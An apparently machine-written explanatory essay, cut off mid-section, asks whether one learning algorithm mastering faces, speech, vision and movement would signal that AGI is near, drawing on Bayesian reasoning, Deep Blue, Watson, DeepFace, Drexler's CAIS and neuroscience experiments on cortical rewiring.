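# Do general-purpose learning algorithms for perception and control signal that artificial general intelligence is near?

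## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers disagree widely about how far off it is, and some have looked for a milestone, an observable achievement that would signal that AGI is near. One proposed milestone concerns perception tasks, such as recognising a face or transcribing speech, and control tasks, such as playing a video game or moving a robot arm. The simplest version of the claim is that AGI would be close if one algorithm learned to recognise faces, follow speech, see and move. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a similar milestone in 2011, with games in place of faces and speech.

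The important word in the claim is "one". Separate programs have recognised faces and transcribed speech for years, but each is a narrow system, built or tuned by engineers for one task or a small family of tasks. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* lists speech and face recognition among the specialisations that it contrasts with general ability. It identifies general intelligence with the capacity to acquire and improve skills, rather than with a large stock of them. The claim is close to this view, since it treats the four skills as unremarkable singly and is concerned with what acquired them.

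### How a network learns

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the formula gives good answers.

A toy network can learn to tell a picture of a face from a picture of a blank wall. Its two inputs are the brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), of a strip where the eyes would be and a strip where the cheeks would be. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The output should be 1 for a face and 0 for a wall. Both weights start at 0.5. The first picture is a face with dark eyes (0.2) and bright cheeks (0.8), so the output is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. The learning algorithm raises each weight by half the shortfall times that weight's input, so the eye weight goes up by 0.05 and the cheek weight by 0.2. The same face would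 now give 0.67. The second picture is the wall, with a brightness of 0.8 in both strips. The output is 1.0 instead of 0, so both weights fall by 0.4. The face would now give only 0.27, which is worse than at the start. The next round with the face recovers some of that progress, and after many rounds the weights settle near −1.67 for the eyes and +1.67 for the cheeks. The output then depends on how much brighter the cheeks are than the eyes, a rule that came from adjusting the weights and not from a programmer.

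The learning algorithm here is the correction rule, the procedure that turns data into a trained model. The architecture is the layout someone chose before training, with two inputs, two weights and one sum. The weights are the two numbers that training produces, and they determine what the trained network can do. Real networks have many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. They can have billions of weights or more, but they learn by essentially the same correction rule.

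The same layout can also process sound. The two inputs become the loudness of the low-pitched and high-pitched parts of a short recording, and the output should be 1 for a vowel (0.8 and 0.2) and 0 for a rush of noise (0.8 and 0.8). The same correction rule produces weights of +1.67 and −1.67, which are the face weights with their signs swapped. One algorithm has now learned a simple visual task and a simple hearing task. But the vowel network outputs −1 for a face, as the face network does for a vowel. No single pair of weights works for both tasks, so a network that did both would need more weights and some way to tell a picture from a sound.

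In this example every picture comes with its correct answer. Control tasks seldom offer one, since nobody can list the right muscle command for each hundredth of a second. Reinforcement learning works without correct answers. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, define it as learning from the rewards and punishments that result from actions. A network that plays a bat-and-ball game might start by moving left or right with equal probability. When it wins a point, the algorithm makes the moves that led up to the point more probable, and when it loses one, less probable. Most of those moves didn't affect the result, so it takes a great many games for the useful ones to stand out.

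### Four things that can be general

"General-purpose" can describe a learning algorithm, an architecture, a single set of weights, or a product built from several models. People often switch between these meanings, which changes the claim.

A general learning algorithm can train on faces in one run and on speech in another, and produce a good model each time. A general architecture is a model layout that suits both kinds of data. The standard example is the transformer, which most language models use. A general set of weights is a stronger claim, because the same trained numbers must handle both faces and speech without retraining. A product can appear to have general weights when it doesn't. For example, a phone that unlocks by face recognition and takes dictation may use a separate narrow model for each feature.

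A learning algorithm can be general even if each model it trains is narrow. In January 2022, researchers at Meta released data2vec, which used one learning algorithm for images, speech and text. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2022), it beat existing techniques at recognising images and speech and matched leading language models at understanding text, which surprised the researchers. But it could learn only one of these skills at a time. Once it had learned to recognise images, it had to start from scratch to learn speech.

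How far data2vec went toward meeting the perception half of the milestone depends on what "one algorithm" means. It went much of the way if the phrase means the learning algorithm, but made no progress if it means one trained model that sees and hears. Both readings are natural, and a forecaster who had the second in mind would have been wrong to change their forecast much because of progress under the first.

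The same confusion between a learning algorithm and a trained model spoils theoretical comparisons. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent. By definition, AIXI achieves the best possible average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. The paper points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure together. A finished language model has already absorbed its training data, so AIXI would have to see the same data for a comparison between them to be fair.

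Asking whether a fully general learning algorithm exists is too easy, because AIXI is one on paper. But AIXI is incomputable, so no machine can run it and engineers can at most approximate it. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large transformer, may do better on any particular set of benchmarks. The claim is interesting only if the algorithm runs on real hardware and learns these tasks well from an amount of data that someone could collect.

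Burnell and colleagues recommend that testers evaluate an AI system whole, with its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the software around it, much as if a person were judged more intelligent for using a calculator. This seems the right policy for judging whether AGI has arrived, but it hides whether a single algorithm produces the system's abilities. A product that sees, hears and moves is evidence about a single algorithm only to someone who knows what is inside.

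### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on military technology. Legg came up with it independently in 2001, and people have since defined it in several ways. Legg used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

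Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*) tries to put such definitions on one scale. It rates a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard, and is rated as either narrow or general. A September 2025 revision renamed the fourth performance level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and still listed no public general system above the first level.

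| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | not applicable | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
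| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

Morris and colleagues think many earlier definitions of AGI correspond best to level 2 in the general column, "Competent AGI". Genewein and colleagues use the same threshold, which is about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

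Morris and colleagues class AlphaZero as narrow in the table, although this DeepMind program used a single learning algorithm to master chess, shogi and Go, in separate training runs. Their own principles require this, because the first is that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not the process by which it does it. The use of one algorithm for all three games is a fact about process. On this definition, then, a fact about a learning algorithm could be evidence that AGI is on the way, but it could not itself amount to AGI.

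Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the two-valued scale treats generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five levels, the highest being an agent that can fulfil the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. This scale is better, but it still counts tasks. A separate scale of six degrees will be useful for describing how much a system shares between its tasks.

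Definitions of AGI differ on whether it requires physical abilities. Morris and colleagues hold that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of general intelligence, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, a variant of the "Coffee Test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A system that could prove theorems and run companies but could not cook could be an AGI by Morris and colleagues' definition but would fail Marcus's cooking test.

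Whether AGI needs a body affects how to interpret an algorithm that learns to move. If AGI does not need a body, it does not require movement, and success at it counts as evidence only to the extent that it reveals something about the algorithm. If AGI does need a body, it must be able to control one, and as long as algorithms fail at this, AGI has not arrived.

Google DeepMind's follow-up to the Levels, a framework by Burnell and colleagues, divides cognition into ten faculties, and the milestone mainly covers two. Recognising faces, following speech and seeing belong mainly to perception. Movement belongs to generation, the faculty of producing outputs, which includes motor control as well as writing and speaking. The other eight are attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The milestone does not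 establish learning in their sense, because the algorithm learns mostly during training, under the developers' supervision, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a system that keeps acquiring and retaining skills afterwards. They observe that many current systems learn only in training or within a single input. The claim therefore assumes that success in two faculties, if one algorithm achieves both, is informative about the other eight.

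### How near is near

Here, "near" means within five years. The figure comes from questions about AI that the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed to researchers from 2011 to 2013, according to the dates in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). An early version asked whether they could think of any milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. That period is short enough for a forecast to be publicly proven wrong.

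The meaning of AGI is less settled. Several of Kruel's respondents complained that "human-level" was vague, and his later questions specified AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. That list leaves out perception and movement. By that wording, AI has come a long way. Genewein and colleagues mention runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and one that moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still don't regard current models as general enough to be AGI. Legg now separates "minimal AGI", which does the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which extends to new scientific theories and symphonies. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six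 years after minimal AGI. The choice of definition can therefore shift a predicted date by as much as the whole five-year window.

Under these definitions, the claim raises three questions. Does a practical algorithm of this kind exist, and in which of the four senses is it general? Is its existence evidence about AGI at all, given that AGI is defined by what systems can do? If so, how strong is that evidence?

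Answering yes to the last question would take strong evidence. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that the median forecast among the twenty experts who gave full figures was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2035. Suppose someone with that forecast saw the milestone reached in 2012. Before seeing it, they would have put the chance of human-level AI by 2017 at under 10%, or odds of less than one to nine. To raise that chance above 50%, the milestone would have to be more than nine times as probable if human-level AI was coming within five years as if it was not.

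## Why might one general algorithm be stronger evidence than many specialised ones?

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A result that was likely either way has a ratio close to one, so it should hardly change a forecast, however impressive it looks. The argument for treating one general algorithm's success as a milestone is that it would be considerably more likely if artificial general intelligence were near, while most successes by narrow systems were likely either way.

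### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster puts the chance that AGI is near at 10%. A team then announces a program that transcribes speech as well as a professional typist and does nothing else. The forecaster thinks such a program had a 90% chance of existing by now if AGI is near and a 70% chance if it isn't. On these estimates, AGI would be near in 100 of 1,000 situations, and the program would exist in 90 of those. It would also exist in 630 of the 900 where AGI isn't near. AGI is therefore near in 90 of the 720 situations with the program, so the announcement raises the forecast from 10% to 12.5%.

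Suppose the news is instead that one learning algorithm has learned to recognise faces, follow speech, see and move. The forecaster gives this a 0.6 chance if AGI is near and a 0.15 chance if it isn't. It would happen in 60 of the 100 situations where AGI is near and in 135 of the other 900. The new probability that AGI is near is 60 out of 195, or about 31%.

The general success was less probable than the narrow one under both hypotheses, but it is stronger evidence because it is four times as probable if AGI is near as if it isn't. Difficulty alone would not make it stronger evidence. A feat with a 0.05 chance whether or not AGI was near would be surprising, but it would leave the forecast at 10%. To raise the forecast, the general algorithm has to be difficult for some of the same reasons that AGI is difficult.

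Much of the argument therefore depends on the 0.15 chance that the algorithm would appear if AGI were not near, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 0.3, the likelihood ratio would be 2 instead of 4, and the forecast would rise only to about 18%. With the 0.6 held fixed, the forecast would pass 50% only if the forecaster thought that chance was less than 1 in 15, which would make the ratio more than 9.

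Many narrow successes can be weak evidence even together, because they share causes. Faster chips, larger datasets and more engineers help with every task at once, so a forecaster who was certain that AGI was far away would still expect good face recognition to follow good speech recognition. The successes would be independent only if, for someone who already knew whether AGI was near, one made the next no more likely. In that case, the ratios of ten successes would multiply to about 12 and the forecast would rise to 58%, well above the result for the general algorithm. Even six would be enough to overtake it. At the other extreme, a single cause produces all ten successes, for example because engineers have learned how to build a good system for any task they choose. The ten together then have the same ratio as the first one, and the forecast stays at 12.5%.

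| Observation (invented numbers) | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow success | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Ten narrow successes, treated as independent | 0.35 | 0.028 | 12 | 58% |
| Ten narrow successes with a single cause | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| One general success | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 31% |
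| One general success, if it is easier than it looks | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |

Real cases fall between the two rows for ten narrow successes, probably closer to the lower figure. Teams also choose tasks that look achievable and publicise the ones that work, which makes a run of successes more probable under either hypothesis. The general algorithm's four skills have one cause, so they count as one success with a ratio of 4, not as four successes whose ratios can be multiplied.

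### What people supplied to three narrow systems

A narrow success should have a 0.7 chance of happening even if AGI is not near, because people do much of the work that would otherwise require general intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI systems as ones that humans usually have to reprogram or reconfigure if the context or specification changes slightly. Engineers study the task, decide what matters in it, collect the data and adjust the system until it works, so the system's success partly shows what the engineers can do.

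IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the clearest case of a specialised system. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It worked by search, which means trying out sequences of moves and replies, scoring the resulting positions, and choosing the move with the best outcome against good replies. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it had 480 chips designed only for chess and examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match.

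Deep Blue's chips scored a position by checking it for about 8,000 patterns, the large majority of which people had created or tuned by hand. One table of scores covered only rooks, and took account of whether an enemy pawn stood on the rook's file, what guarded the far end of the file and how close the file was to the centre. Another rule gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and his co-authors say this rule was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Grandmasters also compiled a book of about 4,000 opening positions by hand, and where the book ran out, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games steered the program towards established moves.

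After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, its team improved it largely by hand. Campbell and colleagues designed a new chip that raised the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to fix problems they had seen in those games. They spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning the scoring. Automated analysis had a small role; for example, one tool found that the team had set the weights for pawns sheltering the king too low. The search method would work for other two-player board games, but the chips, patterns and game records were useful only for chess. With fast enough chips and enough years of this work, a winning machine was likely whatever the state of AI in general.

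Watson, IBM's next famous machine, looked more general because the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* covers almost every subject. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, reports that Watson defeated two human champions on 14 January 2011 after almost four years of work. According to *Building Watson*, an earlier account by the team (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), its breadth came from combining more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing the evidence for them. A core team of about 20 people ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years. One component compared dates. When a clue asked who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and this component ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Other components dealt with geography, and some clues, such as puzzles with rhyming answers, needed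 special processing. Machine learning combined the components' scores into a level of confidence for each answer. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, so the contest did not test perception.

Yet Watson was less narrow than Deep Blue. In 2008 the team tried its underlying software on a standard research test of question answering, and it answered about 35% of the questions correctly. After the team spent a few weeks adding components from two older systems and retraining the part that ranked answers, it scored above 60%. The older systems, which were built for this test, had scored below 50% on it and below 15% on *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson's software was therefore somewhat general within question answering, as long as people adapted it.

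DeepFace, a face recognition system built at Facebook, learned far more for itself. It was a neural network with more than 120 million weights, and it learned from raw pixels. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) report in *DeepFace* that it was 97.35% accurate on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, with over 27% fewer errors than the best earlier system. But before training started, the researchers had placed 67 anchor points by hand on a three-dimensional model of an average face, and a separate program used the model to turn each photographed face to the front. This put the eyes and mouth in the same places in every image, so the researchers could design layers that learned different filters for different regions of the face. They also had four million photographs labelled with the identities of more than 4,000 people.

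DeepFace's learning algorithm could just as well have trained a network on speech, but the layout of DeepFace's network, its preparation of the images and its weights all suited faces. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about the algorithm than it seems, because nobody can tell from this one task how much the algorithm would have achieved without that help. If the same algorithm also learned a very different task without a new round of human design, that would show how much the algorithm itself contributes. This is the best reason for giving the general success a higher likelihood ratio. People can substitute their own understanding for the machine's on any one task, but doing so takes more work with every task they add.

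Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, made a similar point when Kruel interviewed him. He said a fundamental observation from sixty years of AI was that "generality is hard, specialization is easy", and gave this as one reason why Watson was a greater accomplishment than Deep Blue. His remark supports the view that a general algorithm is unlikely to appear when AGI is not near. But an achievement that hard might also be unlikely in the few years before AGI arrives, so the remark does not settle the likelihood ratio.

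A forecaster doesn't need to decide which kind of system is more intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses this as the "narrow and general dilemma" of whether an agent that performs very well on one problem is more or less intelligent than one that performs well on a wide range. Someone could rate Deep Blue as more intelligent than a general agent and still think it was weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive.

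### The first-step fallacy

Sceptics have long objected to treating successes in AI as steps towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus describing it as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum on which "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

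The first of four fallacies about AI described by Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, illustrates it with the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human being's. Her own examples of systems that people had described as steps towards general intelligence are Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Like Dreyfus, she thinks such descriptions overlook the obstacle of common sense, by which she means basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other agents, together with the ability to abstract from particular cases and draw analogies. If a series of successes hasn't tested common sense, it could continue for decades without bringing AI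 any closer to having it.

For narrow systems, this objection and the argument for the milestone both imply that a win at chess has a likelihood ratio close to one. They differ on general algorithms, and Mitchell's inclusion of GPT-3, which was not built for a single task, suggests that she would apply the objection to those as well. She also names three families of general methods that researchers were citing in 2021 as progress towards human-like AI, including deep reinforcement learning, and she expected the cycle of optimism and disappointment to continue.

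The perceptron's history gives her view some support. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network by Frank Rosenblatt that learned from examples. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Those expectations overlap with the modern milestone, and they rested on a learning procedure rather than a program for one job. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and within a few years funding for AI had fallen sharply. More than half a century after the demonstration, AGI had still not arrived, so anyone who took the perceptron as a sign that it was near was wrong.

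But the perceptron is a poor match for the monkey in the tree. Mitchell calls it a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, which she credits with all the major AI advances of the 2010s. The enthusiasts of 1958 were right that learning networks would lead to major advances, but badly wrong about how soon. A success can therefore be a step towards AGI and still be weak evidence about whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

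In hindsight, GPT-3 also looks different from Deep Blue and Watson, the other two systems on Mitchell's list. The advances that followed those two came mainly from deep learning and owed little to chess chips or Watson's hand-assembled components. GPT-3's broad approach, however, led to models that can construct mathematical proofs and rewrite large programs. Calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence now seems reasonable, although nobody in 2020 could have known how many more steps remained. Three examples judged in hindsight are weak evidence, but they do favour treating general systems differently from narrow ones.

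Mitchell makes a separate point that may be a stronger objection to using the milestone as evidence. Deep networks are prone to "shortcut learning", in which they pick up statistical patterns that give the right answers in a test for the wrong reasons, and then fail when conditions change. A general algorithm that is good at finding shortcuts could pass a face test, a speech test and a movement test without acquiring the skill that any of them was meant to measure, so all its successes would share the same flaw. This possibility makes the milestone more likely in a world where AGI is not near, which is a reason to use 0.3 instead of 0.15 in the worked example. Using 0.6, which would bring the ratio down to one, would require a general algorithm to be just as likely to appear decades before AGI as just before it, and neither Dreyfus's argument nor Mitchell's establishes this.

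### Could AGI be assembled from narrow parts?

The argument so far has assumed that AGI would involve a general algorithm, which some writers deny. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), writes that studying machine learning at first convinced him that AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks" with no connection to real intelligence, but that cognitive science changed his mind. He argues that the brain's algorithms can look as dumb as those of narrow AI when seen up close, and that brains are impressive because they combine their parts in a complex and robust way. He concludes that narrow AI and brains differ in degree and not in kind, and that broad AI could plausibly emerge from a lot of work on narrow AI if people stitched the parts together in the right ways.

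Tomasik also doubts that any single algorithm matters much. In his experience, a machine-learning algorithm matters less than the data it learns from. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued, against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a much better learner would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Tomasik did not expect AGI soon, and put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, assuming no major disasters.

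Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, develops the idea into a full model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In this model, AI systems provide services such as translation or engineering design, and no single system has to do everything. The range of services grows until it covers practically any task, because one of the services is developing new ones. If a client needs something new, AI development tools produce a system for it. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS plays the same role as the "G" in AGI.

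Drexler also disputes the other half of the milestone argument, that a general algorithm would bring general ability. He writes that even an ideal, fully general learning algorithm would "enable but not entail" the learning of any particular skill, because time, information and computing resources are limited. An algorithm that could learn surgery would still need to be trained in it. He therefore considers a general algorithm neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

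The possibility of reaching AGI through assembly mainly weakens the evidence from the general algorithm's success. Suppose that AGI, if it is near, is equally likely to come through a general algorithm or through assembly. The chance of seeing the general algorithm is still 0.6 in the first case, but only 0.15 in the second, the same as when AGI is not near. The average is 0.375, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.5, and the forecast rises from 10% to about 22% instead of 31%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the direction of the change does not depend on them.

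If AGI is assembled from specialised parts, narrow successes gain much less weight as evidence than the general success loses, even though each one supplies a component. Companies would build good speech recognition whether or not anyone ever combined it with anything else, because it is profitable, so its likelihood ratio stays close to one. The arrival of parts that had long been missing, or a sharp fall in the work needed to join parts together, would be better evidence for assembly.

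Watson provides some evidence about how hard it is to join specialised algorithms. Ferrucci and colleagues spent many months encoding published algorithms and fitting them into a conventional design, with no significant effect on the results. They found it difficult to get comparable performance from a published technique once they moved it from its original setting into a complete system. They eventually replaced nearly everything, including the architecture and the way they worked as a team. After that, they could add components quickly, as the few weeks spent on the other question-answering test show. This suggests that assembly can work once a good framework exists, but every part of Watson served to answer questions in text. Joining a chess program, a face recogniser and a robot controller into a system that could learn a fourth job is a much larger problem.

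In Drexler's model, AI solves this problem by taking over the development work, so he treats the automation of AI research and development as a leading indicator of faster progress. The automated developers would do what engineers did for Deep Blue, Watson and DeepFace: analyse the task, find the data and tune the result. In this account, generality lies in the process that builds the systems rather than in the systems themselves, and a forecaster who accepts the model should watch that process more closely than any algorithm for perception and control.

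General systems have done better since 2019 than Drexler expected. Four years after his report, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas large language models were a single general technology providing many different ones. He still thought his model fitted reality quite well, partly because developers were adapting general models to particular tasks. Even so, the success of general models is a reason to give assembly less weight than the general route, and so not to lower the ratio all the way to 2.5.

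Tomasik's version of the argument depends on the claim that the brain combines many distinct algorithms, each unimpressive by itself. If most of the brain instead learns in one way, whatever the input, then the only known example of human-level intelligence would be evidence for the general algorithm.

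## Does the brain show that one learning algorithm can be enough?

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet that Douglas and Martin (2007) put at 85% of the human brain, looks much the same from one region to the next. It has layers of cells throughout, and groups of neurons running across the layers form columns about half a millimetre wide. The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered these columns in the 1950s and proposed in 1978 that they all do qualitatively similar processing. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his claim that nothing is intrinsically motor about the motor cortex or sensory about the sensory cortex. On this view, the visual cortex handles sight because it gets its input from the eyes, and it would have handled sound if that input had come from the ears.

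The engineer Jeff Hawkins took this further in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, where he credited Mountcastle with the idea of a "common algorithm" for the whole cortex. Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle had written only of a similar processing function. Regions could process signals in a similar way but learn differently. For example, they might all sharpen the contrast between neighbouring signals, but each region might adjust its connections by a different rule.

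In his lecture slides *Deep Learning*, Andrew Ng (2013), an AI researcher then at Stanford and Google, called the stronger idea the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. He had a practical reason to like it. Engineers at the time designed separate features by hand for images, audio and text, which took much of their time. If the cortex finds its own features for every sense by one procedure, a machine with that procedure could do the same, and the algorithm would look like the main thing missing from AI. Ng called deep learning "our best shot at progress towards real AI".

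His slides also included a hint that such a procedure was within reach. Sparse coding learns a set of patterns and describes each patch of an image as a sum of a few of them. When Ng's group trained it on photographs, it learned edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. But Ng also reported that most of the feature-learning algorithms he compared found similar edges, so the resemblance does little to identify the brain's algorithm. Ng has since told students that he doesn't know whether the brain uses one algorithm or a handful, and that nobody knows what the algorithm would be.

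In its most natural form, the hypothesis is about a general learning algorithm and a general architecture. It doesn't imply general weights, because each region would learn its own connection strengths, just as the toy network needed different weights for faces and vowels.

The most developed version also covers movement. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, propose that every column combines what it senses with information about how its sensor is moving. A column that receives signals from a fingertip could learn the shape of a cup by tracking where on the cup the finger is. They write that, as far as anyone knows, every column also has a motor output. Even columns in visual regions send signals to a structure that moves the eyes. If they are right, one kind of unit does both perception and control, as the milestone requires. But the repeated circuit itself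 is hard to identify. Douglas and Martin wrote that it had "proved elusive" a century after anatomists first suspected it, although partial descriptions of it exist.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The most famous evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In newborn ferrets, his team diverted nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the animals were adults, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, by Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, found that these cells were grouped by the angle of the lines they responded to most strongly, a hallmark of visual cortex. The team had changed only the input to the thalamus and had not touched the cortex.

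In 2000 Sur's group tested whether the animals could use this pathway. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. Then they showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets responded as if they had seen a light, not heard a sound. Destroying the normal visual relay on that side made no significant difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex eliminated the response to light. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although less sharply than with normal vision.

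Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that neuroscientists have read too much into results like these. They say that a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal animal, and thereby changes behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex did receive a new input. But detecting a light is a generic task that doesn't depend on the new preference for angles, so in their view the experiment did not show that the area had taken on a new function. They favour the explanation, which Sur's group had also offered, that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the input.

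The stripes test suggests that the animals could do a little more than detect light. Even without that result, Makin and Krakauer's explanation supports much of the one-algorithm hypothesis, because if hearing and sight already use similar operations, one procedure may well be enough for both. Their objection is stronger against extending the idea to the rest of the cortex. They note that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and has a different layout from the sensory areas.

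### Visual cortex without sight

Studies of blind people can test this idea without surgery. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they read braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, blind people made twice as many errors reading braille when magnetic pulses disrupted their visual cortex as when the pulses were aimed at the air.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that visual cortex has become touch cortex in these readers. The pulses disrupted braille reading more over visual cortex than over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if visual cortex were only helping with touch. The effects of pulses can also spread to other regions, and a later study found that pulses impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the trouble with braille may not have been tactile. Most of the non-visual activity is in higher visual areas, many of which respond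 a little to touch or sound in sighted people too. These areas also keep their specialities. For example, one that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of bodies in blind people.

Experiments on deaf cats gave a similar result. Researchers temporarily switched off small areas of cortex by cooling them in three cats that had been deaf since they were eight days old. When they cooled a higher auditory area that normally locates sounds, the cats almost stopped turning towards visual targets on the side opposite the cooled area. The same cooling did not affect this response in hearing cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no such effect in the deaf cats, while cooling a visual area abolished the response in both deaf and hearing cats. In the deaf cats, the higher auditory area had begun to help locate things by sight.

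Most babies who have strokes around birth have lifelong disabilities. If cortex were interchangeable, they should recover well, because other regions could learn the lost functions. Language sometimes recovers, but in the matching areas of the opposite hemisphere, which are already active during language tasks in healthy people. Children born with cataracts can see some things immediately after surgery, even at age 12, so other senses had not completely taken over their visual cortex.

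The best reply comes from research on language and mathematics. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review studies in which the visual cortex of people blind from birth responded more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar. Its activity also varied with the difficulty of arithmetic. Greater activity went with better performance on grammar tasks. Several of these effects were weaker in people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if young cortex is more flexible. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, and don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. But they think that stronger versions of existing inputs cannot explain such specific responses.

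If the visual cortex of blind people does process grammar, that would be better evidence for a general learning procedure than the ferret experiments, because grammar has much less in common with sight than hearing does. The evidence so far comes mostly from brain scans, which can't show whether a blind person needs the visual cortex to understand a sentence. Makin and Krakauer also consider the experiments on complex tasks too confounded to settle the question.

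### Does anyone need to see faces to have a face area?

In most people, the fusiform face area, a small region near the base of the brain, responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Monkeys have several similar regions, called face patches. The patches' positions hardly vary between individuals, which suggests to some researchers that they are inborn. If a general learning algorithm builds them instead, they should not appear in an animal that has never seen a face.

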